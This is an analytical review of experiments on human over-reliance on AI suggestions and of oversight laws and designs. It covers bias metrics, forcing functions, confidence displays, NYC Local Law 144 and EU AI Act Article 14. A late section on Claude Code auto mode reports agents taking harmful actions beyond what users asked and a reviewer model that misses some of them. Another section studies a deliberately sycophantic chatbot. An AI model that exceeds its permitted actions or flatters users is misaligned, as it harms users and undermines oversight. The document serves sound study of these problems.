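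After a tutorial, 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers used the dashboard for about 17 minutes. Most correctly identified the most disadvantaged group. But on a test of how well they understood the dashboard, the median score was about 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards. People already familiar with fairness metrics felt they understood more, but this feeling didn't match their test results. The human resources employees did about as well as the job seekers.

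The dashboard's design may explain how people found the bias without understanding the metrics. It listed the three groups with the most bias on its main page and showed the values in traffic-light colours. That is enough to find a disadvantaged group, but the participants never had to judge an applicant, and a recruiter who doesn't know what the ratio measures could easily draw the wrong conclusion about one.

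### Telling people about a bias in loan decisions

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative experiment on whether people act on a bias metric. It analyses the decisions of 350 Americans who each judged 20 loan applicants in two rounds of ten. A model predicted whether each applicant would repay on time, and the participant then made their own prediction.

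Goyal and colleagues took real loan records, added an invented gender and university to each one, and trained the model to be biased against women. In every round, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time, a female-to-male ratio of 0.67.

Some participants saw each applicant's gender, a protected feature. The others saw the applicant's university instead. The university was a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected one, because the model marked down applicants from women's colleges. Some people in each group also saw a bar chart that explained each prediction by showing how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant.

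Between the rounds, all participants learned about the 80% rule and read that the model's acceptance rate for women was only about 65% of its rate for men. Some of those who saw universities also saw a chart showing which colleges were associated with women. The rest read only a general note that a model can discriminate through proxies.

The table shows how the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates changed in people's own decisions. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

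| What changed | Gender shown | University shown | University shown, with college chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations added, before any disclosure | −0.13* | −0.10* | – |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | +0.09 | +0.10* | +0.16* |
| Both, compared with neither | +0.01 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

(The −0.10 in the first row covers everyone who saw universities, because the college chart came later.)

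Explanations by themselves made decisions less fair. When the applicant's gender was visible, people with explanations rated the model 0.89 points less fair on a five-point scale, so they had noticed the bias. Yet they accepted women 13 percentage points less often than people without explanations. When the university was visible, explanations didn't help people notice the bias, and they accepted women 7 percentage points less often.

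Participants' comments suggest that the explanations gave them reasons to agree with the model. Some people whose explanations showed a women's college counting against an applicant wrote that the applicant hadn't gone to a good college. People without explanations relied more on their own opinion of the school.

Disclosing the bias without explanations had no significant effect on the fairness of decisions. People who also got the college chart were more likely to call the model unfair, but their decisions didn't become significantly fairer. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing a bias metric by itself. The result is discouraging, but it isn't conclusive because each of these groups had only about 50 people. When gender was visible, the estimated gain was 0.09 with or without explanations, with a margin of error from roughly −0.02 to 0.20 for the group without them.

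The clearest gains came when people saw universities and had explanations. After the disclosure and the college chart, they accepted women 10 percentage points more often, or about one extra woman for every two participants. But these gains did little more than undo the harm from the explanations, since people who had both explanations and the disclosure decided about as fairly as people who had neither (last row of the table).

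The second round also had no group without the disclosure, so some of the change may have come from practice, or from a survey question between the rounds about whether the AI was fair to both genders.

Among people who saw applicants' universities and had explanations, accuracy fell by one or two percentage points after the disclosures. Goyal and colleagues had built the bias against women into the loan outcomes as well as the model, so agreeing with the biased predictions would tend to raise a person's accuracy score. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people made worse decisions.

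People who started with more general trust in AI made less fair decisions in the first round and were less likely to notice the bias against women's colleges. The link between trust and unfair decisions weakened after the disclosures. But some people were unmoved, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others didn't know which predictions to change, or couldn't remember which colleges were for women.

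### Fairer results without better judgement

Explanations can also make decisions look fairer without helping people catch more errors. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to decide from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. The AI suggested "professor" for six of the seven men and one of the seven women. In fact, three of the men and four of the women were professors.

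Everyone saw the same suggestions. One group got no explanation, another saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband".

Without explanations, people mistook 41% of the female professors for teachers, but only 22% of the male ones. This gap of 19 percentage points shrank to about 10 when explanations highlighted gendered words, and grew when they highlighted words relevant to the job. Accuracy was between 57% and 60% in all three groups, and the differences weren't significant.

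The gap shrank because people who saw gendered words overrode the AI more often when it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one. They also mistook somewhat more of the male professors for teachers. Gallaga's university summary of the research, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, reports that overrides were 4.5 percentage points more likely with gendered words than with job-related ones, but no more accurate. People who rated the AI as least fair overrode 52% of its suggestions, compared with 31% for those who rated it as most fair, but were no better at choosing which suggestions to reject.

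This experiment suggests one reason to show users bias metrics. People who saw job-related words rated the AI as much fairer than those who saw gendered words (3.5 against 2.5 out of 5), although the suggestions were identical. An impact ratio would have been 0.17 for both groups, so showing it could have warned the people who were reassured by the job-related words. But they couldn't have used the ratio to tell which of the women were professors. They might have responded like the people who saw gendered words, who overrode more suggestions but were no better at choosing which ones to override.

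### A bias display beside each suggestion

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a bias display placed next to the AI's suggestions. Forty-eight Americans decided whether to grant parole under three conditions, in varying order: without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. The chart showed the size and direction of the bias and how much each feature contributed to it.

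Daish and colleagues conclude that the bias display made decisions fairer. They measured how much each participant's rate of denying parole differed between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, regardless of which group was denied more often. The average gap was smallest with the display.

However, participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with AI recommendations and 32 with the display. A gap measured this way shrinks as the number of decisions grows, even for someone with no bias. If a person tosses a coin for every candidate and sees *m* candidates from each group, the expected gap is

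$$\text{expected gap} = \frac{1}{2^{2m}}\binom{2m}{m}$$

For 4, 8 and 16 candidates per group, this comes to 27.3%, 19.6% and 14.0%.

| | No AI | AI recommendation | AI recommendation and bias display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average gap by race, in percentage points | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Average gap by sex, in percentage points | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Expected gap from tossing a coin | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

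The racial gaps are almost exactly what coin tosses would produce. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort the results, but the coin-toss calculation suggests that those unequal numbers could explain the whole improvement. The experiment would have needed the same number of decisions in each condition to show a real effect.

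Displaying bias metrics didn't significantly change how often participants agreed with the AI. They agreed 58.9% of the time without the display and 56.6% with it. Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. Participants found the version with the display the hardest to use.

People had little reason to respond to the display. The recommendations were right half of the time, and the bias values were randomly generated, so they couldn't help anyone identify which recommendations were wrong. The experiment leaves open whether an accurate display would help.

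### Warnings about flattery and disclosed limitations

Evidence from other kinds of disclosure suggests that people may change their opinion of an AI more readily than their decisions. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined AI that flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had told to take the user's side.

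One group saw no label. A second saw a banner throughout the conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third group's banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group saw that warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less and rate it as less objective. But neither significantly reduced people's belief that they had been in the right, or made them more willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

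The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The warnings lowered ratings of objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. They also lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09, but this was not significant. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a warning as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more, and the data don't rule out an improvement of that size in people's belief that they were right for either warning. The warnings may have had a small influence on both opinions and behaviour.

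A warning about flattery also differs from a bias metric because it contains no number and concerns people's view of their own conduct, which may be harder to change than their view of a job applicant. Still, the result resembles the one for biased writing assistants, where warnings didn't reduce the shift in people's opinions.

Disclosing a system's weaknesses can even raise trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced the result. Before starting, one group learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the AI's prediction for the same lesion. Another group got only basic information and no examples.

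People who knew about this limitation reported trusting individual predictions at about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 for those who had only basic information. The difference may have come from the examples of confident and uncertain predictions they had also seen, since a group that saw such examples without learning about the limitation reported almost as much trust (71). Another possible explanation is that they took the openness as a sign of a trustworthy product.

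Ventura and colleagues also compared people's trust with the AI's performance on the cases they saw. The disclosure changed this measure of calibration in some analyses but not others, and calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. Which cases people saw explained much more of the variation than the information they got beforehand. Participants rated their trust but never had to act on a prediction, so the study doesn't show whether the disclosure affected reliance.

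Displaying a bias metric could cause the same problem. If users take the metric as evidence that the bias is under control, they might accept more of the biased suggestions. None of these experiments tested this with a bias metric.

### Published audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, the best-known law on bias metrics in hiring, requires employers to make the metrics public. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers who use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results on their website, and tell applicants that they use the software.

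The summary must include impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the software gives scores, the ratio compares how often people in each group score above the median. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. In the earlier example, the employer would have to publish the 0.70 but not the equal true positive rates.

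Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders usually can't tell whether an employer with no published report has broken the law or has no software that it covers.

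Official enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, when the law was still in force, New York State's comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The law requires employers to publish the audit summary and notify applicants, but not to show the ratios to the recruiters who use the software. An audit could still help if it led the employer to change or drop a biased tool. But compliance figures can't show whether recruiters would decide differently if they saw the ratios.

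### Whether the effect would last

Very few experiments have shown users numerical bias metrics beside live suggestions. Daish and colleagues describe theirs as the first to show people an AI's social bias as they make a decision, with the aim of reducing it. Goyal and colleagues gave participants a real figure, but only once, between the experiment's two rounds. Neither experiment followed anyone beyond a single session, so there is no evidence on whether new users keep paying attention to such a number.

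The expected effect of showing users a bias metric depends on which of the three accounts of early over-reliance is right. If newcomers mainly lack evidence of a tool's faults, the metric should have its largest effect at the start. If users check less as they use the tool more, they will probably also stop looking at a metric that is always on the screen and rarely changes. If effort and the interface matter most, the metric should make little difference at any stage.

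Timing may matter as well. Participants in the loan experiment learned about the bias after ten decisions, when they had already formed an opinion of the model. People who saw the figure before their first decision might use it more, or forget it by the time they needed it. An experiment could test this by showing the same figure to some people at the start and to others later.

Bias metrics can also be unreliable when an organisation has just introduced a tool, because it has few cases of its own. If a fair tool recommends half of all applicants and has screened 50 men and 50 women, the impact ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance about a quarter of the time, and either sex could appear disadvantaged. The supplier could provide a more stable figure from other employers' applicants, but the tool might treat this employer's applicants differently.

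## Changing the task, the training or the rollout instead

Besides giving people information through a bias metric, an employer can change the work itself. For example, a program that drafts replies about company policy could hide its draft until the person in human resources has written an answer, or wait half a minute before showing it. These changes don't require anyone to understand a number, but they take time and can lead people to reject good suggestions along with bad ones.

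### Answering before seeing the suggestion

Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Designers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. With AI, a common version is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the suggestion, so that it can't anchor their answer and they notice any disagreement.

The best-known test is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at photos of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

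| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestions followed | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter, but participants still did much worse than people without AI on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have made more mistakes on the meals the AI got right. By a rough calculation, their accuracy on those meals fell from 72% to 67%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

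Later results are mixed. For *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, answering each one before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer gave it up 94 times out of 203, or 46%. Committing to an answer doesn't guarantee that people will keep it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

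In Ashktorab and colleagues' study of drafted replies, forcing improved the overall quality of the text but did not significantly reduce the damage from the AI's invented facts. People who had to come up with their own answers first on some tasks used more of the AI's text on the tasks that didn't require this, probably to save effort after the extra work.

The added time is a serious problem for embedded suggestions. A 30-second wait on 60 drafts a day adds half an hour. Having people write their own reply first is worse, because someone who has already written a good reply has little use for a draft. An employer could ask for an independent answer on one task in 20, which would take little time and show how often people change their minds after seeing the draft. But Ashktorab and colleagues' results suggest that this might not make people more careful on the other 19.

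### Asking questions about the suggestion

Software can also show the suggestion straight away and then ask the user about it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* with 214 people who reviewed AI output for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, the AI produced a plan and then a draft that followed it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans, such as a missing essential step.

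One group had to identify the assumptions behind the steps of the plan, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental workload. Combining them with the "what if" questions brought no clear benefit. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, however, so a company that chose between the two by asking its staff would probably pick the less effective one.

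The experiment may overstate how well the questions about assumptions work. All the errors were in the plans, and the questions took people through the plan step by step, so they drew attention to where the errors were. In ordinary work, nobody knows in advance where the error is. The researchers also assigned people to the groups in turn, so the groups should have started at about the same size, but only 45 people finished in the group with these questions, compared with 60 in the group without any. If careless people were more likely to drop out, the questions would seem more effective than they are.

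Chen and colleagues had less success with questions that an AI wrote to make people reflect on its suggestions. The questions had a borderline effect on engagement (p = 0.058) and no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.302). Only 18 people received them, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The questions also came late, after participants had answered once alone and once with the AI's suggestion.

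Another option is to make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. For drafted replies, this suggests showing the relevant policy paragraph beside the draft, so that checking takes seconds rather than minutes.

### Adapting to the user's current trust

A delay for everybody also slows down people who are already sceptical. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried intervening only when a person's trust was very high or low. Their participants were members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, answered again after seeing the AI's advice, learned the right answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

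When doctors disagreed with the AI at first, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust in it was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The adaptive AI gave reasons why it might be wrong whenever trust was above 8, and reasons in favour of its answer whenever trust was below 5. In a test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, these adaptations reduced over-reliance at moments of high trust from 56% to 42%, and under-reliance at moments of low trust from 65% to 44%. Few other measures have reduced both kinds of error.

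Giving the counterarguments every time worked less well, and with an overconfident AI it left highly trusting people worse off than giving none. A forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance, and took much less time than pausing on every suggestion.

These results come from groups of 20 or 30 people. They also compare moments when trust was already high or low, and the adaptations may have changed which people reached those moments.

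The larger obstacle is that the method needs people to rate their trust after every problem and to learn the right answer each time. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of answers instead, but their best estimate correlated only 0.51 with the ratings and could not reliably identify moments of high or low trust. The method also can't help with the first suggestion a newcomer sees, because there is no rating yet.

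### Showing how confident the AI is

A confidence display lets people focus their checking on the suggestions most likely to be wrong. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026) with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on half the puzzles.

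The label was helpful on eight puzzles, showing high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one, and misleading on seven. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. The two sets of puzzles also differed, which may explain some of the gap. Nobody worked without labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether a confidence display is better than none.

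Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "calibrated", but the word usually means something weaker. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance. A code assistant that is right 80% of the time could display "80% confident" beside every line and be calibrated, but the labels wouldn't help a programmer decide which lines to check. A useful display has to show higher confidence for right suggestions than for wrong ones.

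Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, studied calibration in the usual sense, the match between average confidence and accuracy. In two experiments with 126 people each, participants decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in every condition, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%.

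Everyone did ten practice tasks and then 30 main ones. In the second experiment, participants also learned whether their AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, and found out the right answers during practice. The table shows the results of the main tasks, with the last column giving the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over people's own first answers.

| AI's stated confidence | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Accuracy gain |
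|---|---|---|---|
| Too high, not disclosed | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| Too high, disclosed | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |
| Accurate, not disclosed | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| Accurate, disclosed | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| Too low, not disclosed | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| Too low, disclosed | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |

The disclosure and feedback helped people recognise the overconfident AI, which 74% identified correctly, compared with 26% before. They then accepted less of its wrong advice but rejected more of its right advice, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. They also lost trust in the AI's answers, although these were as accurate as everyone else's. The two experiments ran separately, so the comparison between them is not randomised.

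Li and colleagues consider accurate confidence figures the real solution. If an AI states 80% confidence on average but is right only 70% of the time, its supplier can correct the figure before users see it, which is easier than teaching every user to discount it.

### Training that includes the AI's mistakes

A newcomer may finish training without seeing the tool fail. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, 36% of the people who practise on 20 ordinary suggestions will see no errors. Trainers can prevent this by including failures on purpose.

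Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested such training in 2008, using a process control simulation in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. Of their 24 participants, those who experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, although the training did not eliminate complacency. With so few participants, the experiment could not reliably estimate how many wrong diagnoses this kind of training would prevent. It also tested a single aid in a laboratory, so it doesn't show how long the extra checking would last at work.

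The main risk is that people learn to expect too many errors. Someone who sees four wrong suggestions out of 20 in practice may conclude that the tool is wrong 20% of the time. Trainers can state the real error rate, but people may still become too suspicious, as they did after Li and colleagues' practice tasks. Training about prejudice has even less support, since taking an implicit association test did not clearly help people resist a biased AI.

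### The first months of a rollout

While a tool is new, an organisation can introduce it in a few departments first, show new users its known failures, and check accepted suggestions more closely in the early months. None of these experiments tested a staged rollout or an early audit, so both remain recommendations. Li and colleagues' practice tasks come closest to a test of onboarding for a modern AI tool, and Bahner and colleagues' training is an older example.

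A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad tool and can show whether the tool helps. If a company with ten departments gives the tool to two a month in random order, the departments still waiting serve as a comparison group. If the most eager departments go first, their results will be a poor guide to the rest. However, a staged rollout makes the last departments wait months for a tool that may be good.

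An early audit can catch errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, and gives staff the ground-truth feedback they need to learn from them. If 2% of the drafts that staff send are wrong, an auditor would have to check 149 sent drafts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At three minutes each, that would take about seven and a half hours.

Auditing only accepted suggestions can't measure over-reliance. If an auditor finds four wrong drafts among those that staff sent, staff may have received four wrong drafts and caught none, or received 40 and caught 36. The auditor also needs to check a sample of rejected drafts, which would show how many good ones staff are throwing away. If staff check drafts less as they use the tool more, an audit that ends after three months could miss the worst period, so a smaller audit that continues would be safer.

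In *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) advise developers based on Microsoft's work on its own products. They derive three design goals from obstacles seen in several studies and build them into a framework for identifying and reducing the risk of over-reliance. They warn that measures against over-reliance can backfire and recommend testing each one with users. This advice fits the evidence well, since several measures reduced one kind of error but increased another. However, the paper does not report a trial of the framework.

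### When approval becomes a habit

Having a person approve everything the AI proposes is the simplest safeguard, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* argues that it often fails because of "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Anthropic's coding agent were accepting 93% of permission prompts at the time. In August 2026, the company made automatic approval the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, while Enterprise customers could still choose. In October, it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

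In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or beyond what the user asked for. The agent then usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user.

This is a vendor's case for its own product, and Anthropic benefits if its agents can work longer without interruption. Its strongest evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, the testers caught only six.

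Anthropic also reports that people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so over-reliance rose from about 83% to 95%. This rise would be expected if people check less as a session goes on, but fatigue explains only a small part of the problem, because over-reliance was already very high at the start. People who reached 50 prompts may also have been those who clicked through fastest. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than programmers at work.

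The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In its earlier account, Anthropic reported that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. It also acknowledged that automatic approval is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. In both accounts, Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

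The experiment shows that frequent approval is a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show that rare approval would be weak too. If 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the reviewer catches 83% of those and wrongly flags 0.4% of the safe ones, as in Anthropic's earlier tests, it flags about 57 actions, 17 of them dangerous. A person asked only about those would see a real danger in nearly one prompt out of three, instead of one in 500, and would have much more reason to read each prompt. Anthropic did not test this arrangement. It reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans and only 3% of its permission prompts, which may mean that people pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions, though plans also leave more room for differences of taste.

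### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law relies on human oversight for AI that it classes as high-risk, which includes software for selecting job applicants. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply such systems in a way that helps the people overseeing them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept output automatically or too readily. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limitations, override its output and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

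These rules do not apply yet. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment earlier that year postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, while the organisation using the system controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and training. That organisation must assign competent people to oversight, but Article 14 doesn't oblige it to make them aware of automation bias. They fear that providers will treat the duty as a simple notice. Disclosure experiments give little reason to expect a notice to change many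 decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should instead require measures that make automation bias less likely, but warn that such measures could make people reject too much good output.

They want the technical standards that support the Act to take account of research on how people use AI. Most of those standards are late. By October 2026, only one, on quality management, had come out, so providers still had no official standard for meeting the requirement on automation bias.
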